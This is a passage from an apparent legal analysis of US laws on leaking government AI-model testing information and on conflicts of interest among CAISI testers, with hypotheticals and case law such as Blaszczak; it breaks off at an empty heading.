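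GSA's final clause took effect on October 19. It replaced the principles with a duty to make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). If an official leaked the tests to a contractor during the contract, the Act would normally not apply, because its ban would have ended when the contract was awarded.

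### Three cases at the boundary

Suppose CAISI tests two companies' models in March, before release. In September GSA opens a competition between the companies, in which the CAISI result counts for 20 points out of 100 and price for 30. In October, before final prices are due, a GSA official tells the stronger company that it is 10 points ahead on the test. The official has broken the Act, because the points are part of the agency's evaluation. If the bids are otherwise equal, the company can raise its price enough to lose nearly 10 points on price and still win, so the public pays more for the same model.

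If a CAISI official had told the company in April that its rival had done badly, the company could have planned a higher price from the start. But the official would not have broken the Act, because there was no procurement in April.

If someone leaked CAISI's original report in October, a court could reasonably decide either way, because CAISI wrote it to assess the model but GSA is now using it to judge bids. GSA could avoid this doubt by commissioning a new evaluation for the competition. A developer could also include its evaluation result in its bid and mark it as proposal information. Greenberg Traurig explains that under the proposed FAR rule, a contracting officer who thought the marking was improper would have to give the company up to 60 days to justify it.

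The Act probably permits a CAISI tester to show a contracting officer a poor result for an unreleased model whose developer is bidding for a contract. The result is not procurement information when the tester hands it over, and in any case the Act does not restrict what a federal agency may receive. Showing the result is still a leak if the developer's agreement allows only people involved in testing to see it.

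The officer has a fair reason to want the result, since buying a model with a serious known weakness would be careless. However, procurement law requires agencies to judge bids on the factors stated in the solicitation. If the officer quietly marked the company down for something else, the company could protest, but only if it learned of the private conversation. Asking every bidder for the same kind of result would be fairer. Once the officer records the result in the evaluation, that record is source selection information, and passing it to another bidder would break the Act. The tester's copy may remain unprotected.

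In the last case, CAISI writes a hacking task in January 2027 and uses it in pre-release tests until the end of 2028. In June 2027 the Army puts the task in its private plan for evaluating bids, and in October it awards the contract. The Act protects the task for about four of those 24 months. During that time the plan doesn't need to be marked, because the FAR protects technical evaluation plans without a label. If the Army cancelled the competition in August, the protection would end then, unless the Army planned to resume the competition.

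The Army could instead print the task in the solicitation. Every bidder would then see it at the same time, but CAISI would have to stop using it.

A developer whose model CAISI tested in February might already have the task in its server logs. That would give it an advantage over a bidder that CAISI had never tested, even if no official had leaked anything. The developer also would not have illegally obtained source selection information, because the task was not part of any procurement in February. The Army could avoid the problem by writing a new task, which would also let CAISI keep using the old one.

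## Which laws forbid officials to disclose testing information

Outside procurement, the law that applies to a leak depends mainly on whose information it was. Officials who knowingly disclose classified information or a company's secrets usually commit a crime. An official who discloses an unclassified scoring plan that the government wrote breaks an ethics rule but may not break any criminal law.

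### Companies' secrets

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) applies most directly. It forbids federal officers and employees to disclose, without legal authority, certain company information they received through their work, including trade secrets, processes, operations and "style of work". An official who breaks the Act must be removed from office and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both.

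A CAISI tester who described OpenAI's safeguard design to an engineer at Google would violate the Act even if the tester took no payment and OpenAI lost no business. OpenAI's release plans would probably count as information about its operations, although a launch date is not a trade secret in the ordinary sense. Most test results probably would too, because they describe how an unreleased product works.

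Prosecutors must prove that a federal officer or employee disclosed confidential information, according to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived Department of Justice manual. In *United States v. Wallington* (1989), a federal appeals court held that the official must also have known the information was confidential. A tester who honestly believed that a developer had already announced a feature would therefore not be guilty of disclosing it.

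The Act does not cover most contractors' employees, although it covers private-sector staff who join an agency under one federal exchange programme. Its wording seems to cover only people who are officials when they make the disclosure, so it might not stop a tester who resigned from telling a new employer about a rival's model. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that the injured company cannot sue under the Act. Prosecutions are rare: TRAC, a research group that compiles federal enforcement records, counted two in the 2026 fiscal year up to August.

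Companies that do research with a federal laboratory under a cooperative research and development agreement get some further protection from 15 U.S.C. 3710a. The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information obtained from its partner. For up to five years, its director can also protect information that the research produces, if it would have been confidential had it come from the partner. This protection could cover test results, and possibly test items that CAISI and a developer wrote together.

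The statute does not specify a mental state or a penalty. An official who violated it would face discipline, or prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act if the information was about the company. NIST has a cooperative research agreement with OpenMined, but the terms of NIST's testing agreements with developers are not public, so it is unclear whether the statute governs those agreements.

### The ethics rule on nonpublic information

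One ethics regulation, 5 C.F.R. 2635.703, covers all four kinds of testing information. It bars executive-branch employees from trading on nonpublic information. They also may not allow its improper use "to further his own private interest or that of another", whether through advice, recommendations or "knowing unauthorized disclosure" (quoted in LegalFix's *Use of nonpublic information*).

An official can violate the regulation without gaining anything, because the developer's interest is also private. In one of the regulation's examples, an Army Corps of Engineers employee who is active in an environmental group may not give the group nonpublic plans for a dam without following agency procedures.

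A federal regulation defines information as nonpublic if officials get it through their federal jobs and know, or reasonably should know, that the public does not have it. A scoring plan can therefore be nonpublic even if it is not marked confidential. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still listed the rule in August 2026.

The penalty is agency discipline, from a reprimand to dismissal, so it has little effect on someone who has already resigned. The rule also does not bind contractors' employees, whose duties depend on their contracts and any nondisclosure agreements they have signed.

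### Classified benchmarks

The NSA's benchmarks and threshold have stronger protection because they are classified. Under section 793 of the Espionage Act, anyone who wilfully gives national defence information to a person not entitled to receive it faces up to ten years in prison. If the information is spoken rather than handed over in a document, prosecutors must also show that the speaker had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country.

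That extra requirement could matter if an official told an American company the threshold. The official might argue that disclosing one number to one domestic company could not harm the country. Prosecutors could answer that a dangerous model might then avoid designation, or that the number might spread.

The Act covers contractors as well as officials. It also covers an engineer who receives such information without authority and wilfully passes it on. Even an engineer with a security clearance is entitled to the information only if they need it for official work.

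An official who knowingly takes classified documents home without authority, intending to keep them there, faces up to five years in prison. An official who mishandles classified information can also lose their security clearance, and with it any job that requires one.

### Trading on test information

Federal securities law forbids trading on important nonpublic information in breach of a duty of trust. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed that executive-branch employees owe such a duty to the government and the public. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can seek a civil penalty of up to three times the profit.

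An official who sold Anthropic shares after seeing an alarming test result would be fairly easy to prosecute. If the official instead told an investor, prosecutors would have to prove that the official benefited personally, which can include giving the information to a relative or friend as a gift. Securities law would not apply to a developer that only used leaked criteria to pass a test, because it would not have traded any securities.

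Different rules apply to prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. Two provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act cover government information. One bars federal employees and agents from trading on nonpublic information from their jobs, and the other bars anyone from misappropriating federal information to trade. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) notes that neither requires prosecutors to prove the information was property. The maximum sentence is ten years.

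The first prosecution of this kind concerns Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army Special Forces soldier. Prosecutors accuse him of making more than $400,000 on the site Polymarket by betting on the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on December 7, according to The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says*.

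For the commodities fraud charge, prosecutors must also show that his contracts were "swaps", meaning that the event he bet on was associated with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. The judge left that question for the trial, according to Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026). A bet on when an AI company will release its next model should meet the definition more easily, since the release is itself a commercial event.

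| Law | Test criteria | Test items | Results | Developer material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act | Not if they reveal nothing about a company | Only if they reveal something about a company | Probably | Yes |
| Cooperative research statute | Unlikely | Possibly, if the research produced them | Possibly, for up to five years | Yes, if it is confidential and such an agreement exists |
| Ethics rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
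| Espionage Act | If they are national defence information, as the NSA's probably are | Same | Same | Same, though less often |
| Securities and commodities law | Only if someone trades on them | Only if someone trades on them | Only if someone trades on them | Only if someone trades on it |

### A free tip about the pass mark

Suppose a CAISI tester tells a friend at a developer that a model will pass a safeguard test if it refuses 90% of harmful requests, and that every request will be in English. CAISI wrote these criteria itself and never classified them. The friend pays nothing and does not trade shares.

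A tester whose tip about the government's criteria helps a private company has broken the ethics rule. The Trade Secrets Act probably does not apply, because the criteria concern the government's work, not a company's. The Procurement Integrity Act does not apply either, because the government is not buying anything.

The White House order on frontier models does not fill this gap. Its one section on criminal enforcement directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. In any case, the president could not create a crime by executive order.

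That leaves the general laws against fraud and theft. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors must prove a scheme to obtain money or property, as Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026) stresses. A separate statute, 18 U.S.C. 641, punishes anyone who steals or converts a "thing of value" belonging to the government, with up to ten years in prison if it is worth more than $1,000. Neither law would apply unless the criteria counted as property or as a thing of value.

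### *United States v. Blaszczak*

The closest precedent involves the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that sets what federal health insurance pays for treatment. Between 2009 and 2014, a CMS employee, Christopher Worrall, gave advance information about rate changes to David Blaszczak, a former CMS employee who advised hedge funds. Blaszczak passed it to Theodore Huber and Robert Olan, partners at the fund Deerfield, which bet against the shares of companies that rate cuts would hurt. The trades made more than $5 million, according to law professor Donna Nagy's *Supreme Court's Recent Interpretation of Wire Fraud* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

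A jury acquitted all four men of the traditional form of securities fraud. Nagy thinks prosecutors may have failed to prove that Worrall received a personal benefit. The jury convicted all four of wire fraud and converting government property. It also convicted Blaszczak, Huber and Olan under a newer securities-fraud statute, which the appeals court read as not requiring a personal benefit.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld the convictions in 2019. A few months later the Supreme Court decided *Kelly v. United States*. In that case, New Jersey officials had closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge to punish a mayor who had not endorsed the governor. The Court held that the officials had misused their regulatory power but were not guilty of wire fraud, because they had not tried to obtain money or property.

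The Justice Department then changed its position, deciding that, after *Kelly*, confidential government information typically counts as property only if it has economic value to the agency that holds it. It therefore asked to drop those charges against the four men that required the information to be property.

In the Second Circuit's *USA v. Blaszczak* (2022), two of the three judges agreed that the leaked information was not CMS's property. They described the rates and the timing of their announcement as "regulatory in character". Unlike a newspaper, CMS does not sell information, and the leak had no direct effect on the government's finances. The agency also kept control of the rates, since it could still change, delay or abandon them. The majority reasoned that if altering an agency's decision does not take its property, learning the decision early cannot do so either.

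The opinion also describes a case closer to developer material. A jury found an employee of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation guilty of taking documents with plans for liquidating four banks in a crisis, but the trial judge overturned the verdict. The Justice Department dropped its appeal after *Kelly* because it saw no meaningful difference from the Medicare case. A tester who took a developer's safeguard designs might therefore also escape the theft statute, but could still face the Trade Secrets Act's lighter penalty.

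### The dissent

Judge Richard Sullivan would have upheld the convictions. In 1987 the Supreme Court had held that the *Wall Street Journal* had a property right in its unpublished columns, because it was entitled to keep them confidential and use them exclusively. Sullivan saw no good reason to treat an agency's unpublished decisions differently.

Sullivan also thought the majority had misread *Kelly*. The bridge officials had changed a government decision, while the hedge funds needed the rates to stay the same until they had finished trading. Sullivan also pointed out that property does not need a market price, since people own their relatives' diaries and baby shoes even if nobody would buy them.

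The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers filed a brief supporting the defendants in *United States v. Blaszczak*. It argued that if agencies could create property by labelling information confidential, the fraud and theft laws would become official-secrets acts. An official who told a reporter about an unannounced policy could then face years in prison.

Sullivan's distinction between altering a decision and obtaining information is persuasive, but the defence lawyers identified a serious problem with using such broad statutes against leaks. A law covering only a particular kind of information could punish the sale of Medicare rates, or of test criteria, without threatening every official who talks to the press.

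### Limits and later rulings

The majority left open the possibility that some government information is property. It left in place *United States v. Girard* (1979), in which the same court had held that the identities of drug informants were a thing of value to the Drug Enforcement Administration. Leaking them would have interfered with investigations and endangered people.

The decision also binds federal courts in only three states. NIST and the NSA are based in Maryland, which is in the Fourth Circuit. In *United States v. Fowler* (1991), that court upheld a Boeing employee's conviction over secret Pentagon planning documents and treated government information as a thing of value. The Ninth Circuit, which includes OpenAI and Anthropic's home state of California, has read the theft statute more narrowly, to exclude intangible information. If the Justice Department were willing to prosecute,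 the result might therefore depend on where it brought the case.

The government dropped all remaining charges against the *Blaszczak* defendants in December 2023. Nagy argues that the Supreme Court's May 2025 decision in *Kousisis v. United States* undermined the *Blaszczak* ruling. In *Kousisis*, a painting company had lied to win construction contracts from a state agency. The Court held that wire fraud does not require the victim to lose money, and that *Kelly* applies only when interfering with regulation was the object of the scheme.

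Nagy's argument weakens the majority's point about the government's finances. But the painting company had obtained contract payments, which are plainly money, so the Court did not have to decide whether confidential information is property.

Two months later, in *United States v. Chastain*, the Second Circuit also made it harder to prosecute people for misusing businesses' information. The defendant worked for OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, and bought items that he knew would soon appear on its homepage. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that prosecutors must now prove that misappropriated business information had commercial value to the company. Judge José Cabranes dissented, arguing that a company's right to exclusive use of the information was enough. Akin Gump's *Recent Developments in the Law of Federal Property Fraud* describes *Chastain* as a logical extension of *Blaszczak*.

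In October 2026 the trial judge in Van Dyke's case, Margaret Garnett, allowed the wire fraud charge to proceed. She compared military plans to the informants' identities in *Girard*, because the government gets most of the value of advance information about an operation from keeping it secret. This was one district judge's pretrial ruling, and an appeals court could disagree.

### How the cases apply to an AI test

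An unclassified threshold looks much like the Medicare rates in *Blaszczak*, because it shows how an agency will make a decision and the agency can change it after a leak. A court following that case would probably not treat the threshold as property.

Prosecutors would have a better argument about test items. An item may become useless as a test once it leaks, much as a drug investigation may fail once its target knows the informant's name. CAISI is also not a regulator, and it uses the items to find out what a model can do. A defendant could answer that replacing the items takes only staff time, which the Supreme Court in *Kelly* treated as incidental to the scheme. No court appears to have decided a case about leaked test items for AI models.

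Prosecutors might do better to charge a conspiracy to defraud the United States, under 18 U.S.C. 371. This offence covers agreements to obstruct a lawful government function by dishonest means, and carries up to five years in prison. The majority in *Blaszczak* confirmed that the fraud does not have to involve property, and sent two conspiracy convictions back for a possible new trial.

If a tester and a developer's manager secretly agreed that the company would train its model on leaked test items and present the score as genuine, they would have conspired to defeat the test. A casual tip to a friend is a much weaker case of conspiracy, because the two may not have agreed to deceive the agency.

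Bribery law applies if the official receives something in return for disclosing information. Under 18 U.S.C. 201, an official who corruptly accepts anything of value for breaching an official duty faces up to 15 years in prison, and so does the person who gives it. A promised job can count as something of value. The law also covers people who act on the government's behalf, which may include a contractor who runs tests for CAISI.

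The tester in the earlier example, who gave a friend the pass mark without getting anything in return, would therefore probably face discipline but no criminal charge. Dismissal is a serious penalty for a career civil servant, but a weak deterrent for someone who already plans to leave for a job in the industry.

### The developer that receives a leak

No general federal law makes it a crime merely to learn unclassified government information. If an official volunteered CAISI's scoring plan to a company that then used it to prepare, the company would probably commit no offence, although its testing agreement might forbid this. The company would be at greater risk if it had asked for the plan, because it might then have joined a conspiracy.

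If a leak contains a rival's trade secrets, a company that knowingly receives the stolen secrets and intends to profit at the rival's expense can be guilty of a federal crime under 18 U.S.C. 1832. The individuals involved can face up to ten years in prison. The rival can also sue the company, though it cannot sue the official under the Trade Secrets Act. But it would have to find out about the leak and prove that the company acquired or used its secrets.

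Deliberately lying to a federal agency about something important is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison under 18 U.S.C. 1001. If CAISI asked a developer whether it had seen the test items and an employee knowingly and falsely said no, prosecutors would not have to prove that the items were property. If CAISI never asked, the company could often stay silent.

The Federal Communications Commission puts a more direct duty on companies. Anyone it regulates, or who practises before it, must promptly notify its inspector general if they receive written nonpublic information that they know or should know was released without authority, according to a rule reproduced by CustomsMobile. The commission can sanction those who wilfully fail to report.

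A similar duty for AI developers would apply even to a company that received leaked information without asking for it. It should also cover conversations, because people can easily share a threshold aloud.

### Whistleblowing

The law authorises officials to report wrongdoing to their agency's inspector general, so such a report is not a leak. The Whistleblower Protection Act forbids agencies to retaliate against employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Another statute forbids interference with employees' right to give information to Congress.

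Suppose a CAISI employee finds emails in which a manager gives one developer the pass mark. The employee can send the emails and the scoring plan to the Commerce Department's inspector general. Sending the plan to the developer's rivals to make the competition fair would probably be a leak, because the rivals could learn of the favouritism without seeing the plan.

The Act can also protect disclosures to the press, but not if a statute specifically forbids the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency's own regulation does not count as a statute for this purpose. The ethics rule would therefore not automatically remove protection from an employee who showed a reporter unclassified evidence of a rigged test. Disclosing evidence that contained a developer's trade secrets would be much riskier,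 because the Trade Secrets Act is a statute.

The Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover NSA employees. Separate laws protect them when they report concerns to an inspector general or, through set procedures, to the congressional intelligence committees. An employee with classified evidence must send it through a secure channel to a recipient authorised to see it. The law also protects many contractor employees who report misconduct on a federal contract to Congress or an inspector general.

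### Pending bills

Congress could extend confidentiality rules to government-made testing criteria, but its current proposals do not appear to focus on this. The Congressional Research Service identified two proposals in July 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, and the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency, assessment and security testing. The Service's short descriptions do not mention a duty of confidentiality for government testers, but they could easily have omitted one.

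The Civil Rights Act is mainly about discrimination and relies more on independent auditors than on government testers. The AI Security and Innovation Act would be a more natural place for a confidentiality rule because it would write CAISI's duties into law. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

Congress could model a ban on disclosing AI testing information on Section 1902 of Title 18, which covers officials who hold unpublished government information that could affect the price of American farm products. An official who wilfully gives this information to someone not entitled to receive it faces up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to show that the information was property, that anyone paid for it or that the recipient traded on it.

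The crop law would need some changes to work for AI tests. It covers information that officials must withhold until a fixed time, but an agency may keep a test item secret indefinitely. It also requires proof that officials actually knew of any agency rule they broke. That requirement would protect an AI tester who misunderstood how much feedback to give, but CAISI would have to write down what its testers may tell developers.

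## Conflict-of-interest rules for the people who test

Conflict-of-interest rules keep officials away from tests whose results could benefit them or people close to them. These rules apply before a leak, while disclosure laws punish officials after one.

Conflicts of interest are common in AI testing because the government recruits from the industry it tests. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) observed that most researchers who can evaluate the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to private employers. Developers pay staff partly in shares, so a recruit may own shares in a company whose models the office tests. Many recruits also expect to return to the industry because it pays far more than the government.

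Experience at a developer can make someone a better tester, because someone who has built safeguards knows where they tend to fail. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models, as Transformer noted. He left in 2021, long enough ago that the federal rule on former employers no longer applies to him.

### Financial interests

The main rule is a criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 208, which forbids executive-branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter if they know it will affect their own finances. *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a summary from the Office of Government Ethics, lists the others whose interests count as the employee's own: a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, an organisation the employee works for or helps to run, and anyone with whom the employee is negotiating a job. A tester whose husband owns Google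 shares therefore has the same conflict as one who owns them herself.

Testers are barred from a matter only if it has a close causal link to their financial interests. If a test could affect a company's share price only through a long series of other events, the tester may take part.

A violation carries up to a year in prison, or five years if it is wilful. Prosecutors do not have to show that the official acted unfairly, so a tester who owned the developer's shares but scored its model honestly could still be guilty. Prosecutions are rare, however. TRAC counted two in the 2026 fiscal year.

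The usual remedy is recusal, in which an official withdraws from a matter that poses a conflict of interest. Selling the shares also works. Officials with small holdings may not need to do either, because the Office of Government Ethics exempts such holdings. In 2002, it raised the limit on securities of companies directly involved in a matter from $5,000 to $15,000 (Federal Register, 2002). The limit is $25,000 for shares in a company that is affected but not directly involved, such as a competitor. For matters that affect a whole industry, an official may hold $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in total. Diversified mutual funds are exempt whatever their value.

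These limits apply only to publicly traded securities. A tester with $1,000 of Anthropic shares could not have used the exemption until the company went public in November 2026, but the same holding is now well below the limit.

Agencies can also ban holdings altogether. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, forbids certain employees from owning shares in commercial banks. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations (*5 C.F.R. § 2640.204 Prohibited financial interests*), an employee who bought $2,000 of bank stock in breach of the ban could not rely on the $15,000 exemption.

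An official can get a waiver, which is written permission to work on a matter despite a conflict of interest. The person responsible for appointing the official must first decide that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's integrity. A waiver lifts only the ban on taking part and does not allow the official to disclose anything.

### Former employers and relatives

A tester who has sold every share may still feel loyal to old colleagues. The impartiality rule, 5 C.F.R. 2635.502, therefore restricts work that involves anyone the official worked for in the past year. It also covers members of the official's household, close relatives, and the employers of a spouse, parent or dependent child. If a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt the official's impartiality, the official must stay out unless the agency authorises the work. In deciding, the agency can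 consider how hard it would be to reassign the work.

The Code of Federal Regulations (*5 C.F.R. Subpart E*) gives the example of an official who tests aircraft electronics for the Defense Department and whose sister-in-law takes an engineering job with the contractor's parent company. Because the parent is a large conglomerate, the official may reasonably decide to keep testing. This argument would be weaker for an official with a relative at OpenAI or Anthropic, because most of each company's business depends on a few models.

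Breaking the impartiality rule leads to agency discipline, not prosecution. The rule's one-year period is also fairly short. Barack Obama made his appointees promise to stay out of matters involving a former employer for two years, according to Point of Order (2009). Joe Biden imposed a similar pledge, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

### When testing is a "particular matter"

These rules apply to "particular matters", which are decisions or actions focused on specific people or on a discrete and identifiable group, such as one industry. Section 208 covers both kinds, but the impartiality rule on former employers covers only matters that involve specific parties, such as a contract, an investigation or an application.

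Testing one model almost certainly involves a specific party, because CAISI examines a named company's product under an agreement with that company. Under Executive Order 14409, the developer also asks the government to decide whether its model is a covered frontier model, which resembles an application. It is less clear that every test is linked closely enough to the company's finances, since a research exercise that nobody uses to make a decision might not be. But after the government forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, an ethics official could hardly call the financial effect of a bad result speculative.

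Test criteria for all developers affect a small, identifiable group of companies, so section 208 should apply, and an official who writes the criteria could not own large holdings in any of those companies. But the impartiality rule on former employers does not apply, because the criteria do not involve a specific party. In another example in the same regulation, a Labor Department employee may help draft workplace safety legislation even though his wife's employer would have to pay to comply.

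An engineer who left Google last week and sold all her Google shares could therefore help set the threshold for Google's next model, but would need authorisation to test it. Setting the threshold seems to need the stricter rule, since a biased threshold would affect every later test.

| Work | Section 208 | Impartiality rule on former employers | Permanent post-employment ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing one company's model | Applies if the result could affect the company's finances | Applies | Applies |
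| Writing criteria for all developers | Usually applies, with higher exemptions | Does not normally apply | Does not normally apply |
| Advising on AI policy for the whole economy | Does not normally apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

### Disclosure and changing jobs

Senior officials must publicly report their assets in broad ranges of value, and report most share trades within 45 days. In *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest*, the watchdog group CREW used these reports to find that Kupor had sold between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of shares in Robinhood, a trading company that was a partner in a programme run by Kupor's agency. CREW asked for an investigation. The filings prove that Kupor owned and sold the shares, but not that he misused his position.

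Less senior officials file confidential financial reports if their work could affect private companies. Most CAISI testers probably file either these reports or none, so outsiders cannot check whether a tester owns shares in a developer.

Limits on job-seeking apply before formal negotiations begin. An official who sends a CV to a developer, or does not turn down an approach from one, must stop working on matters that affect that developer. The Procurement Integrity Act adds job rules for officials involved in large purchases.

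18 U.S.C. 207 restricts whom officials can represent after they leave government. Former testers who personally worked on a matter involving specific parties may never contact the government on a company's behalf to influence it. The ban lasts two years for such matters that were under their responsibility in their last year but that they didn't personally work on. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for one year after leaving.

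The law does not stop a tester from taking a job with a developer or advising it privately once there. It makes an exception for former officials who give the government scientific or technical information under procedures the agency accepts. A former tester could therefore sometimes explain a new employer's model to CAISI.

### Temporary advisers

Special government employees are temporary staff whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. Section 208 and the impartiality rule apply to them, but they can keep a private job and its salary, and most file only confidential financial reports. If they serve on an advisory committee, the agency can waive a conflict if it decides that its need for their services outweighs the risk.

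Some outside experts have even fewer obligations. A guest researcher at CAISI who is not a federal employee would probably not be covered by these rules, only by the terms of the research arrangement.

### A tester with shares in a former employer

Suppose a researcher leaves Anthropic in September 2026 and joins CAISI in December with $400,000 of Anthropic shares. Section 208 bars her from testing a Claude model. If the test result moved the share price by 5%, she would gain or lose $20,000.

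She might also have to avoid tests of OpenAI's models, because a bad result for OpenAI could help Anthropic. The Code of Federal Regulations (*5 C.F.R. Subpart B*) has a similar example, in which a member of a drug advisory committee owns $20,000 of shares in the company that makes the only competing drug. The member may review the new drug, but only because the holding is below the $25,000 limit, and the researcher's holding is far above it. Her best argument for testing them anyway would be that several companies compete with OpenAI, so the effect on Anthropic is harder to predict.

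She could sell the shares, though newly listed companies often bar employees from selling for several months. After selling, she could test OpenAI's models and help write criteria for everyone. Until September 2027, she would still need authorisation to test Claude.

If she had owned only $10,000 of the listed shares, section 208 would not have stopped her testing Claude, but the impartiality rule would have.

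### A tester looking for a job

Suppose OpenAI approaches a CAISI tester about a job while he is halfway through testing one of its models. He replies that he would be happy to talk in March, when the test is over. Putting off the conversation does not count as rejecting it, so he must withdraw from the test immediately. If negotiations begin and he keeps testing, he commits a crime under section 208.

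If he withdraws and later joins OpenAI, section 207 would permanently bar him from representing the company to the government about that test, but it would not stop him from privately telling his new colleagues how CAISI designs its hacking tasks. The ethics rule on nonpublic information would no longer bind him.

A nondisclosure agreement that lasts beyond his government job could forbid this, although CAISI would struggle to find out what he said. The ban on representing OpenAI may also cover very little, because he could speak for the company about the test of its next model if CAISI treats that model as a separate matter.

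### An adviser with a stake in a rival

Suppose a White House adviser is a general partner in a venture fund that owns $50 million of shares in an AI start-up. The NSA director asks the adviser whether to designate a Google model that competes with the start-up's. If designation delayed Google and raised the start-up's value by 10%, the fund would gain $5 million.

The fund does not qualify for the exemption for mutual funds, and the start-up's shares are not publicly traded. The adviser might argue that the start-up is too small for the decision to have a predictable effect on it. If that argument failed, the adviser would have to withdraw, sell a stake that may have few buyers, or obtain a waiver.

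David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, received waivers for similar conflicts of interest. He remained a partner in his firm, Craft Ventures, while serving as a special government employee. A March 2025 memo allowed him to work on "particular matters of general applicability" concerning digital assets, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. That wording would not cover a decision about a single company.

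Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the memo in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets. The White House reasoned that the remaining holdings were unlikely to affect his integrity because they made up less than 3.8% of his investments. By that measure, someone with $1 billion invested could keep almost $38 million in an industry while advising on its regulation. The percentage partly reflects how much the person needs the money, but $38 million is still a large amount to gain or lose.

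A second memo, in June 2025, covered AI. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was apparently selling his holdings in major AI companies such as xAI and Meta. But public documents showed that he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance.

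Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him money. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflict in his firm's investments. By law, the White House consults that office but decides itself whether to grant a waiver. Warren wrote that it was unclear whether the office had supported the crypto waiver, and that the public could not check the figures because Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public.

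In September 2025, Senator Warren's office (2025) published another letter asking how many days Sacks had worked, because he might have exceeded the limit for temporary staff. By June 2026 he was co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reported that he welcomed the decision to shorten the review period in Executive Order 14409 from 90 days to 30, saying developers could now comply without delaying new models. None of these accounts alleges that Sacks leaked testing information.

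### A company employee on leave in government

The Office of Personnel Management runs the US Tech Force, which brings technologists into federal agencies for a year or two. More than 20 companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to provide managers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). These managers can take leave from their companies instead of resigning, and do not have to sell their shares.

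A separate criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 209, forbids outsiders from paying federal employees for their government work. The law was a problem because many technology companies give staff shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. In March 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that participants could generally let these shares vest while in government. The office reasoned in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) that the shares reward earlier work and would also vest if the employee took leave for another reason.

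In the opinion's example, a company grants an employee shares in December 2024 that vest every quarter for three years. During a year in government, the employee would receive four of the 12 instalments. If the whole grant was worth $600,000 and the share price stayed the same, that would be $200,000 from a company the government might be testing.

Under conditions set by the Office of Legal Counsel, companies should make any discretionary grants of shares before they choose whom to nominate, so that the shares do not look like a reward for joining the government. They also should not give people on government leave better benefits than people on comparable leave. The office considered a large, publicly traded company in its opinion and did not examine start-ups.

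OPM asked the lawyers to assume that participants would recuse themselves from any matter affecting their home company, so their opinion does not show that recusal would work in practice.

Taking leave from an AI company to test models for the government probably would not remove a conflict of interest. An OpenAI engineer on leave is still an OpenAI employee, so section 208 treats the company's financial interests as the engineer's own, even if the engineer owns no shares. The engineer could not test OpenAI's models or write criteria that would apply to them, and might also have to avoid testing close competitors' models. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2640.203 Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) lets people on leave from universities work on general matters that affect their university along with others, but it has no equivalent for people on leave from companies.

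An engineer in this position could do useful work elsewhere, such as improving the software that pays veterans' benefits, but could do very little at CAISI. No Tech Force participant is publicly known to work there.

Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW that he would not have allowed someone with shares in AI companies to advise the government on AI. Cynthia Brown of CREW asked whether participants would serve the public or their private employers.

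"I think we can deal with the ethics issues," Kupor said in Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). For example, he promised to keep company employees out of purchasing decisions, according to Fortune (2026). OPM told the Justice Department that participants would work on specific technology projects and not make policy. Participants could still test models under both promises, because testing can be a technical project that involves no purchase.

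### The removal of Collin Burns

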